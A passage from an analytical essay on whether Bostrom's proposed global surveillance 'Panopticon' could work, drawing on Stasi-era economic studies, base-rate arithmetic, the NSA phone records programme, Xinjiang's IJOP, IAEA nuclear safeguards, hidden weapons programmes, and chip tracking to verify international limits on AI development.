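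### The lasting cost in East Germany

Because the Stasi spied more in some places than in others, economists can estimate the harm its surveillance did. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties could mislead, since the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or distrustful. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made the laws for the whole country, but each district's Stasi office decided how to secure its territory, so neighbouring counties could be similar in most ways and still have quite different numbers of informers.

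A county might still have attracted informers for some reason of its own. To remove that influence, Lichter and colleagues predicted each county's density of informers from the average in the rest of its district, and used the prediction in place of the actual density. They also found that the number of informers in the 1980s was unrelated to differences between the neighbouring counties in the 1920s and 1930s, such as unemployment or election turnout. This suggests that the more heavily watched counties had not been worse off to begin with.

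They then took East Germans who had joined a household survey in June 1990, and linked each to the county where he or she had lived before the Wall fell. The survey followed these people for two decades. An increase of 0.14 percentage points in the share of informers, which is one standard deviation and more than a third of the average share, had these effects:

- Trust in strangers fell by 0.1 of a standard deviation.
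- The share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points.
- Monthly income among people in work fell by €84, or about 5 per cent.
- The share of time that people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points.
- The probability of becoming self-employed fell by 1.6 percentage points.

A loss of €84 a month is about €1,000 a year, several times the $140 that Bostrom allows for running the Panopticon. If the Panopticon reduced people's earnings by even a fifth as much in a country as rich as Germany, the lost earnings would exceed the cost of running it.

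The Panopticon might do less harm than the Stasi did, because a camera does not require anyone to betray a friend. Lichter and colleagues find that differences in education explain much of the economic loss, and they link those differences to lower trust. But the Stasi also kept suspected dissidents out of university and punished their relatives, which an enforcer interested only in weapons would have no reason to do. On the other hand, no part of East Germany was free of the Stasi, so the study could only compare more surveillance with less, and its results would not include any damage that was the same in every county.

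The effect on trust is also disputed. D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, used the same household survey and also compared places on either side of district borders, but found no relationship between surveillance and trust, education or wealth. They found that surveillance made people more conformist. Decades later, people from heavily watched counties were less impulsive and inquisitive, more likely to hold mainstream political views and warier of changes such as the introduction of the euro. They were 3.6 percentage points more likely to hold fixed-interest savings, virtually the only kind available in East Germany, and 3.2 points less likely to have a loan other than a mortgage. Both studies find economic effects that lasted long after the surveillance ended, but their explanations differ.

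There is less evidence of an effect on invention. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), the first version of Lichter and colleagues' study, reported fewer patents per person in heavily watched places. The abstract of the version they published in 2021 does not mention patents.

### How surveillance could weaken the enforcer

A more cautious population would invent less and leave the world poorer. But it might suit an enforcer willing to accept stagnation, because people who avoid risk and keep to accepted opinions probably start fewer rebellions.

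Conformity endangers the enforcer when it spreads to the enforcer's own staff. D'Acunto and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which managers agree with their supervisors to seem competent, so useful information does not reach the top. An enforcer needs officials who report that a detector has failed or that a policy is making enemies, but officials under constant observation may prefer to say nothing. An enforcer staffed by AI would avoid this problem only if its systems were more likely than people to report bad news.

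Catherine Brewer, in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022), first assumes that good people run the surveillance, that it works extremely well and covers the whole world, and that the public has agreed to it democratically. Even then, she expects people to think less freely and to avoid seeming odd. She also worries that governments would come to depend on surveillance and neglect their other defences against catastrophe. Surveillance that caught more threats could therefore make the ones it missed more deadly, because a society that no longer stockpiled vaccines or trained emergency workers would suffer more from an undetected pathogen.

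Brewer then drops these conditions one at a time. If the people in charge were not reliably good, they could use the system to suppress anyone who might remove them. Once the system had closed off other ways of causing mass harm, malicious people would try to get jobs within it. If some countries refused to take part, plotters could work there, and some could attack the rest of the world from a distance. She concludes that ubiquitous surveillance is probably a bad idea, but says she is not very confident in her arguments.

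Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in that government, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. But he points out that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This depends on the project remaining careful after its founders have gone.

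Some critics go further and argue that a world government would add to the dangers it was created to remove. To stay in power, it would want better weapons and AI than anyone else, so it would develop the technologies it forbade to others. It would also have reasons to hold back inventions that might shift power away from it. A cheap vaccine or another strong defence, for example, could end the world's vulnerability and with it the public's reason for tolerating surveillance. Having the power to prevent a catastrophe also does not guarantee that a government will use it. Many governments already pay farming and fossil fuel subsidies that do more harm than good, because the people who benefit are well organised. Better surveillance would not answer these objections, because they concern the government's motives.

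Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalises some people, the enforcer responds with stricter surveillance, and this radicalises more. If every 100 new plotters led to measures that produced another 50, the additions would shrink each round, from 100 to 50 to 25, and the total would never exceed 200. If every 100 led to 100 more, the number would keep growing. Nobody has measured this ratio. The East German studies cannot provide it because they describe typical people, and a household survey would not detect a rise in the apocalyptic residual from one person in a million to ten in a million.

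Radicalisation would have to be severe to cancel out the immediate benefit of effective surveillance. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of plots but caused ten times as many people to plot, successful attacks would still fall by 90 per cent. Radicalisation matters more over a very long reign, because the enforcer needs its hazard to keep falling. Stricter surveillance of the same kind would not stop plots that exploit a weakness shared by all the checks, and those plots would increase in proportion to the number of plotters. Ćirković recommends deradicalisation programmes, and suggests that people who turned against a totalitarian government may be easier to win back because they had moral reasons for opposing it.

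### Whether less crime could pay for it

Bostrom thinks that at $140 per person the Panopticon would plausibly pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, even leaving aside the catastrophes it prevented. If it worked as advertised, it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, and states could spend less on police, courts and prisons. He adds that people might trust one another more if they had less reason to fear being cheated or attacked, which could make new kinds of business and social life possible.

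The saving on crime is plausible if the price is $140. At $950 the system would cost about 6 per cent of world output, which smaller budgets for police and prisons would be unlikely to cover. The gain in trust is more doubtful. Neither East German study found that surveillance increased trust, and Lichter and colleagues found that it reduced trust. But the Stasi's purpose was to protect the regime, and a system that reliably caught burglars and fraudsters might have a different effect.

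The savings also conflict with Bostrom's idea of keeping the system mostly on standby, because it can only earn back its cost by running all the time and enforcing ordinary law. That gives many more people a reason to resent it or look for ways around it. Brewer expects governments to widen its use anyway, because once they have paid for the cameras and computers, policing one more kind of offence costs very little.

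Waiting to build the system until a threat appeared would postpone the expense, but Bostrom doubts there would be time. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and the warning could be as short as hours or days. A state that wanted the protection without the everyday policing would therefore have to pay for most of the equipment in advance, with no savings from reduced crime to offset the cost.

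## Telling a plot from ordinary activity, and stopping it in time

An enforcer that recorded everyone would still have to recognise a plot in the recordings and reach the plotter before he finished. Bostrom writes that whether this is feasible depends on how long it takes to put the destructive technology to use, how observable the steps are, and whether the enforcer can distinguish those steps from behaviour that should stay legal.

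The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have been easy to catch on all three counts. It took years and vast factories, and hardly anything else looks like a uranium enrichment plant. At the other extreme, Bostrom imagines "very easy nukes" that anyone could build at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. The camera around the builder's neck would show every movement of his hands, but for most of the afternoon the work might look like mending a lamp.

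The three conditions interact because the enforcer's time to act starts when the plot first looks different from innocent activity, which may be long after the plot begins. If someone grows microbes for a year exactly as a home brewer would, and then spends an hour on a step that no brewer takes, the enforcer has an hour to stop them.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, or one in a million, are plotters, and the enforcer has a test that catches 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The test catches 7,992 plotters and misses eight, but it also flags about eight million innocent people. Even with a test this accurate, plotters are so rare that someone it flags has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being one. That is still about a thousand times the chance for a person picked at random.

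Most tests produce a score, and the enforcer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. With a higher threshold, the test flags fewer innocent people but misses more plotters. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that innocent people's and plotters' scores follow two separate bell curves, spaced so that the third row matches the figures above.

| Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed, out of 8,000 | Innocent people flagged per plotter caught |
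|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 614 | 1 |
| 800,000 | 55 | 100 |
| 8 million | 8 | 1,000 |
| 55 million | 0.8 on average | 7,000 |
| 614 million | 0.008 on average | 77,000 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.000000008 on average | 800,000 |

The last row shows a miss rate of one in a trillion, which an enforcer might need over a million years. The enforcer would have to flag four-fifths of humanity to reach that rate with this test alone. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, but moving the threshold of any test reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The enforcer needs a better test or more information to reduce both.

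Bostrom thinks that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. These standards are nearly the same, because a group of people who each have a 1 per cent chance of being plotters would contain about 99 innocent people for every plotter. To meet either standard, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. At that rate, the table has 800,000 innocent people in prison and 55 plotters still free, instead of eight.

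These figures are for a test that everyone takes once. If AI assessed everyone daily, with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate and independent errors, about 31 per cent of innocent people would set off at least one false alarm within a year. To limit false alarms to 800,000 a year, the AI could wrongly flag only one in every 3.65 million daily assessments of innocent people. In practice the errors would cluster, so the same home brewers would set off repeated false alarms while most people set off none.

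### What real systems have caught

No government has tested a whole population for plotting as accurately as this, but two have collected data on most of the people in a large territory. From late 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) gathered records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, explains how the NSA searched the records and what the searches achieved.

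Analysts began each search with a phone number that one of 22 officials had approved on reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism, rather than looking for suspicious patterns across the full database. They could then see every number up to three contacts away. If each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would reach more than 420,000 numbers. The NSA used about 300 starting numbers in 2012, which at that rate would reach over 120 million numbers.

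Starting from known suspects eases the base-rate problem, because a suspect's associates are more likely than strangers to be plotters. But this advantage must fade quickly with each step away from the suspect if the third step takes in hundreds of thousands of people.

Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. After Snowden's leak, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of successes, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Board, which had access to classified material, examined all 12. In five, the records only helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In another six, they mostly repeated what the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) learned by other means.

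The twelfth case was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab. He was the only unknown suspect the programme had arguably identified in seven years, and he was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme. The Board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

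The programme missed at least three plots, against the New York subway, an airliner on Christmas Day and Times Square. We know about these because the NSA intercepted emails about the subway plot and the other two attackers tried and failed. We can't calculate a miss rate from these three because nobody knows how many plots there were, including any that the plotters dropped.

Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if no burglar has yet come. That is a fair point about rare events, but the programme failed to warn of three attacks that did happen. This record is weaker evidence about a system like the Panopticon, which would capture conversations and activity inside homes as well as phone records.

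The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, comes closer to testing everyone. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports what security specialists found when they took apart a copy of the app officials use to communicate with it. IJOP tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors everyone's use of electricity and petrol stations. It flags behaviour its designers consider abnormal, such as using unusually large amounts of electricity, carrying a phone registered to someone else or leaving one's home area without police permission.

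The app also treats it as suspicious if someone avoids the front door, does not socialise with neighbours or uses any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. A profile that matches any of 36 "person types" triggers an alert to the authorities, the South China Morning Post reported.

Human Rights Watch concludes that countering genuine terrorism is not a central goal of the system, since many of these behaviours have no clear connection with violence. As a detector of plots, IJOP has an extremely low threshold. Credible estimates put up to a million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps, though IJOP did not necessarily select them all. The Chinese government said in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly, but even if all 13,000 were terrorists, a million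 detainees would mean about 77 for each terrorist. Bostrom expects people to accept a ratio close to this only after losing several cities.

Officials are supposed to evaluate the people IJOP flags before detaining them. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. IJOP had apparently flagged them, and officials had then evaluated them and sent them to political education. The list doesn't show how many other people officials let go. But official documents state that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the IJOP app scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks. A reviewer therefore risks more by releasing a suspect than by detaining one, so the review may remove few false alarms.

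Outsiders cannot tell how many plots IJOP has missed, because the government tightly controls information about violence in Xinjiang. If attacks became rarer, that might be because the police had locked up a large part of the population, not because they could pick out plotters. Preventive detention also hides false alarms, because an innocent detainee cannot show that he would have done nothing if left free.

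An enforcer could try to estimate how many plots it misses by comparing two unrelated detectors, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose cameras expose 90 plots and informers expose 80, with 72 plots on both lists. The cameras found 90 per cent of the informers' plots, so if they also found 90 per cent of all plots, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 98, which leaves two that neither found. But the method cannot reveal misses caused by a weakness that every detector shares. If another ten plots had some feature that hid them from both cameras and informers, the lists and the estimate would be the same.

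### How reliably AI interprets a scene

The Panopticon needs AI that can recognise objects and hand movements in the pictures from eight billion cameras. The best models can usually interpret a simple picture but still make occasional elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of a group of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

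On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The questions come in families of four close variants. When the researchers measured how often the models were right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

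An enforcer could not infer its own error rate from this exam. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so it probably overstates how often AI misreads an ordinary scene. But it may understate how often AI would misread a plotter's scene, because nobody had arranged the mugs to deceive the camera. Recognising objects is also not enough, since a model that correctly identifies every jar in a kitchen may still be unable to tell which one contains a pathogen.

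The pattern of errors matters as much as the rate. The five best models each succeeded at least once on every family of questions, which suggests that they had the necessary ability but did not use it every time. A second look would often correct such lapses, but not a mistake that a model makes every time it sees the same thing. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are also easy for people, reports consistent weaknesses in current models on tasks ranging from reading text to tracking objects.

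### Asking before arresting

A system that watches continuously can look again, and its officers can question people or send an inspector before they arrest anyone.

Further checks can quickly remove false alarms. Suppose a second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it. It would flag about 8,000 of the eight million innocent people whom the first check flagged, along with 7,984 plotters, so half the remaining suspects would be guilty. After a third such check, only about eight innocent people would still be suspects. But each check also clears about eight plotters, so the number of plotters missed would rise from eight to 24. The enforcer could compensate by lowering the threshold of the first check and questioning more people.

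Questioning eight million people for five minutes each would take about 670,000 hours. At $10 an hour per officer, that would cost $6.7 million, or about $2.4 billion a year if it happened every day. Bostrom's budget for the whole Panopticon is over $1 trillion. A high rate of false alarms would therefore be tolerable, at least financially, as long as the usual response was a short conversation.

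Follow-up checks are a good answer to the base-rate objection if they bring new information. An inspector who takes a sample from the jar learns something the camera could not detect, but one who only asks what is in it may learn nothing, because a plotter can say "yoghurt" as convincingly as anyone else. Asking also warns the plotter that somebody suspects him, which gives him a reason to hide the evidence or act sooner.

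### The race between detection and response

To stop a plot, the enforcer has to notice it, decide what to do and get someone to the scene before the plotter does something irreversible. A long plot leaves plenty of time, but officials can waste it. By early 2000 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, had a US visa, but it neither told the FBI nor put him on a watchlist.

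In San Diego, Mihdhar stayed with a long-time FBI source. He left the country in June 2000 and returned the next year. In 2001 the CIA and FBI missed four further opportunities to renew the search for him and a fellow hijacker. Some officials later argued that bulk phone records could have revealed where he was. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board replied that the government had failed to share what it already knew, and could have found his phone number without collecting everyone's phone records.

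AI systems that share a database would be unlikely to make this mistake. But Bostrom's safeguards against abuse include showing each official only the information the task requires. The stricter those limits are, the more easily two harmless-looking clues could stay with different officials.

The New York subway plot of 2009 left the authorities only days to stop it. On 6 and 7 September the NSA intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States urgently asked an al-Qaeda courier about making explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching his home around the clock on 7 September. Two days later he set off by car for New York, followed by FBI agents, and arrived the next day. Police stopped him on a bridge, supposedly for a random drug search, and let him continue. Then an associate told him investigators had been asking about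 him. He flew home on 12 September, and the FBI arrested him a week later.

The surveillance worked well here, but the plot ended because of the accidental warning. Zazi later said that he and his associates gave up once they knew the government was watching them. Someone in the apocalyptic residual, who does not mind getting caught, might have gone ahead at once.

Investigating that one suspect also took more than 100 agents from the Denver office alone. An enforcer that responded the same way to eight million false alarms would need 800 million agents. It would have to reserve that response for the few suspects who remained after several less intensive checks, and those checks take time.

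That delay can let an act succeed if it takes only minutes. Suppose AI checks each person once a minute and has an even chance of recognising the forbidden act each time. An officer then reviews the alarm and police travel to the scene, which takes 15 minutes in all. If the recognisable part of the act lasts an hour, 45 checks come early enough to be useful, and the plotter has practically no chance of getting past them all. If it lasts 20 minutes, only five checks come early enough, and about one plotter in 32 succeeds. If it lasts ten minutes, the police arrive too late even if the first check catches it.

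Better AI would help with the 20-minute act. If each of the five checks were 99 per cent reliable and their errors were independent, only one plotter in ten billion would get past them all. Better AI would not help with the ten-minute act, for which the enforcer needs a faster response. A nearby drone might arrive in time if no officer had to review the alarm first. A machine on the spot could react within seconds, for example by locking a door or cutting the power.

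Responses that fast leave no time for questions, so the enforcer has to act on the first alarm. With the test described earlier, about 999 of every 1,000 people it stopped would be innocent. That might be acceptable if the enforcer only turned off their electricity for a few minutes, but not if it injured them.

The alternative is to make the act take longer. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a small number of closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that people could not buy their own machines. A plotter would then have to place an order before he could do anything dangerous, and the company could refuse it or report him.

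This works only if the weapon needs something the enforcer can control. If people could make one from household goods in ten minutes, the enforcer would have to identify plotters before they began, from little more than their habits and acquaintances. IJOP's electricity readings and lists of relatives are evidence of that kind. A test based on such evidence would probably be far less accurate than the one that flagged eight million innocent people.

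## Finding hidden laboratories and data centres

A weapons project run by an organisation or a state should be easier to find than one person working at home, because it needs buildings, equipment, money and staff, any of which can give it away. Governments have searched for one another's secret projects for decades, and their record shows how well such searches work against skilled, well-funded opponents.

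### How nuclear inspectors set their standard

States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and its inspectors check that none has gone missing. They count and measure the material, compare the results with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Because no measurement is exact, the agency has to decide how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how many false alarms to accept. An advisory group proposed figures for all four in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines.

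The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

The time inspectors have to notice a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days if the state starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months if it has to extract them from used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it starts with low-enriched uranium. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the agency aimed to detect a loss within one month, three months and a year respectively. A state that took metal the day after an inspection could have its parts ready about three weeks before the inspectors were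 due to notice.

In the same edition, the IAEA gave a target probability for detecting a loss through its accounts of 90 per cent where it wanted a high probability and 20 per cent where a low one would do. It usually set the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of discrepancies it had to investigate. At 5 per cent, a thousand checks on honest operators would produce about 50 false alarms.

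Even the higher target lets one theft in ten go unnoticed, far more than the one in a trillion that an enforcer might be allowed to miss over a million years. The agency can work to a looser standard because the threat of exposure deters governments. Under Aumann and Lindell's rule about when cheating pays, a 90 per cent chance of detection deters any government that would lose slightly more than it hoped to gain, while a 20 per cent chance deters only those that would lose more than five times as much as they hoped to gain.

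These probabilities apply only to material that a state has declared. If a secret plant makes material from undeclared uranium, the accounts will still balance.

### Programmes that stayed hidden

In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit and at other sites. Foreign intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but badly underestimated the effort. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American list of bombing targets included two nuclear sites. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors with far wider powers found more than twenty.

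Iraq had also started a crash programme after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It planned to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel, which inspectors checked only about twice a year, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

Discoveries of undeclared activity in Iraq and elsewhere led the agency to start work in 1993 on ways to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states give inspectors more information and let them visit more places. It also began to evaluate each state's nuclear activities as a whole, instead of concentrating on declared sites.

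A decade after the Gulf War, the US and British governments made the opposite error, asserting that Iraq was again hiding weapons of mass destruction. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month and found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Once a state has hidden a programme, other governments have good reason to distrust its denials, and it can hardly prove that it has nothing left to find. An enforcer that required less evidence after each programme it missed would raise more false alarms, and a false alarm about a state can start a war.

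The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger than Iraq's nuclear one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for routine inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines and vaccines. At its height Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people at dozens of sites, and much of their work was on weapons.

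Western governments had one large clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which was not part of Biopreparat, and killed more than 60 people. US officials suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. The West learned the scale of Biopreparat's work only in 1989, about 15 years after it was founded, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

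Biopreparat's work involved thousands of steps, but the same closed borders and censorship hid all of them from outsiders. A world government would face no closed countries, though a project run by its own officials might have similar protection.

The organisation also had many employees who could have exposed it. If it had an average of 15,000 over those 15 years, they worked 225,000 years in total before one of them revealed its scale to the West. At that rate, a laboratory with 20 staff would operate for about 11,000 years on average before one of them exposed it. One defection is far too little evidence for a reliable rate, and Soviet scientists could rarely travel and risked severe punishment. An enforcer that protected and rewarded informers should do much better. But even if staff were a hundred times as likely to come forward, the small laboratory would last over a century on average.

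### What inspectors can account for in Iran

In Iran, the inspectors knew the programme well and then lost access to it. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The Indian news site ThePrint reported in February 2026 that this, if enriched further, would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities.

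The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, but they also ended the accounting of Iran's nuclear material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. By that meeting, they had been unable to check the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, though the 2001 goal was to notice within a month if such material went missing.

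As of November 2026, the agency also did not know the exact location of an Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day.

The inspectors have some idea of where the uranium is. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, and in March the agency's head said a significant amount was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. A second war had begun on 28 February, and nuclear sites had come under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. These informed guesses may be right, but inspectors can't use them to show that nobody has moved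 a few kilograms.

Satellites still reveal building work. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) describes movement around a fortified complex, though inspectors did not know what was happening inside. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reported in late November that a Washington research institute had identified another deeply buried site, halfway between two of Iran's main nuclear centres, where visible work had begun nearly a year earlier. One analyst thought it might be a missile base but said it was too early to tell. So satellites can help an enforcer decide where to send inspectors, but the inspectors still have to go inside to find out what a site is for.

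The agency treats a denial of access as a warning sign, so Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is not a failure of detection. But the agency cannot force its way in. An enforcer with its own police or army could, though force can also make nuclear material harder to track. The strikes on Iran removed most of the country's known capacity to enrich uranium, but they left inspectors unable to account for the uranium it had already enriched.

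### How much doubt governments accepted in 1963

Governments cannot calculate how much doubt to accept. In the years before 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. They asked for 20 inspections a year in 1960. By early 1963 they would accept seven, but the Soviet government offered two or three.

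If there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten were secret tests, seven random inspections would have about an even chance of finding at least one test, and three would have about one chance in four. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number of inspections would make detection nearly certain, and no scientific threshold lies between them. Better seismology explains part of the fall from 20 to seven. The remaining gap was political, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying, while President Kennedy needed a treaty that two-thirds of the US Senate would accept.

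The three governments never closed the gap. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but left underground tests legal.

Both sides could accept some doubt because a few secret tests would not have overturned the balance of power between them. An enforcer could accept some doubt about a rival army for the same reason, but not about a laboratory growing a pathogen. It also could not simply permit whatever was hardest to detect.

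### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Governments that agreed to limit AI would face the same choice between keeping accounts and searching for secret sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such an agreement. Each country would first have to locate the computers capable of training advanced AI. Some would be declared, meaning that their owners had reported the machines and their workloads, and the rest would be undeclared. Checking what the declared machines are doing is a separate problem.

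Scher and Thiergart think that tracking AI chips from the factory onwards would be a more reliable way to find undeclared machines than searching for secret data centres, mainly because developers can increasingly train one AI system across several distant sites. In their example, a training run uses 100,000 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At a single site, the chips would need about 120 megawatts and would probably attract attention. Split across 20 sites, they would need about 6 megawatts at each, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. Even if splitting the chips up made training 30 per cent more expensive, a determined state could afford it.

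Inspectors would also find nothing of interest in most data centres, because more than 80 per cent of the electricity data centres used went on work other than AI. Some would house classified government networks, which no state would willingly open to foreigners.

Chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and count those already in use, starting from what owners declared. They would use cameras and repeat visits to make sure that no chip left its data centre. They could also locate new chips by having them exchange signals with servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that proves the chip's identity, and Scher and Thiergart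 think most chips would first need better protection against tampering.

The count would have to be nearly complete. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, the missing 1 per cent would be enough for the 100,000-chip training run. The chips most likely to be missing are those bought before tracking began.

Other evidence could reveal some of what the count missed:

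- **Electricity use** would expose a very large site. It would be a poor guide to small ones, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so it is becoming less useful.
- **Heat** is another clue, since AI chips need powerful cooling and some of the newest need liquid cooling. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the difference at a small site.
- **Purchases** of chips leave a trail through manufacturers and resellers. The trail is easier to follow if export controls keep the chips in a few countries.
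- **Whistleblowers** and interviews with staff can reveal almost any kind of violation, including the purpose of a project. Scher and Thiergart rate both as likely to be effective.

Biopreparat is a reason to be less optimistic about whistleblowers exposing small projects. A data centre needs few people to run it, and a developer that used AI agents for its research would employ fewer people who could expose the project.

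### The shrinking target

The significant quantity of plutonium was 8 kilograms in both 2001 and 2022. The number of chips that would count as significant keeps falling, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computation. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 in 2024. After five years, the same capability would take 1/243 of the computation.

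The estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That uncertainty compounds into a very large difference over several years. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 100,000 chips today.

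| How fast the requirement falls | Chips needed after five years | Chips needed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 5,100 | 260 |
| Halves every 8 months | 550 | 3 |
| Falls to a third every year | 410 | 2 |
| Halves every 5 months | 24 | less than one |

Nobody should take the last column literally. Any given ability must require some minimum amount of computation, though the amount is unknown. But the estimate was made before AI began to do much of the work of AI research, which Scher and Thiergart expected to make efficiency rise faster.

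If the requirement falls to a third every year, after five years the inspectors in the earlier example could lose track of no more than 410 of their ten million chips. That is one in 24,000, compared with one in 100 at the start. The electricity needed would fall even faster because each chip would also use less. The project's demand would drop from 120 megawatts to about 47 kilowatts, roughly what 40 American homes use.

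Running an AI model takes far less hardware than training one. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier on standard tests. Developers of small models may have tailored their training to these tests, so the real delay is probably somewhat longer. But if developers keep publishing such models, an ability that first appears in a giant data centre could reach home computers within a year or two.

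An enforcer could prevent this by forbidding developers to publish capable models and guarding the models it allowed. Security would have to be very good, because a thief can copy a stolen model any number of times without doing a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep models from leaving the data centres that run them.

### Whether the danger threshold rises too

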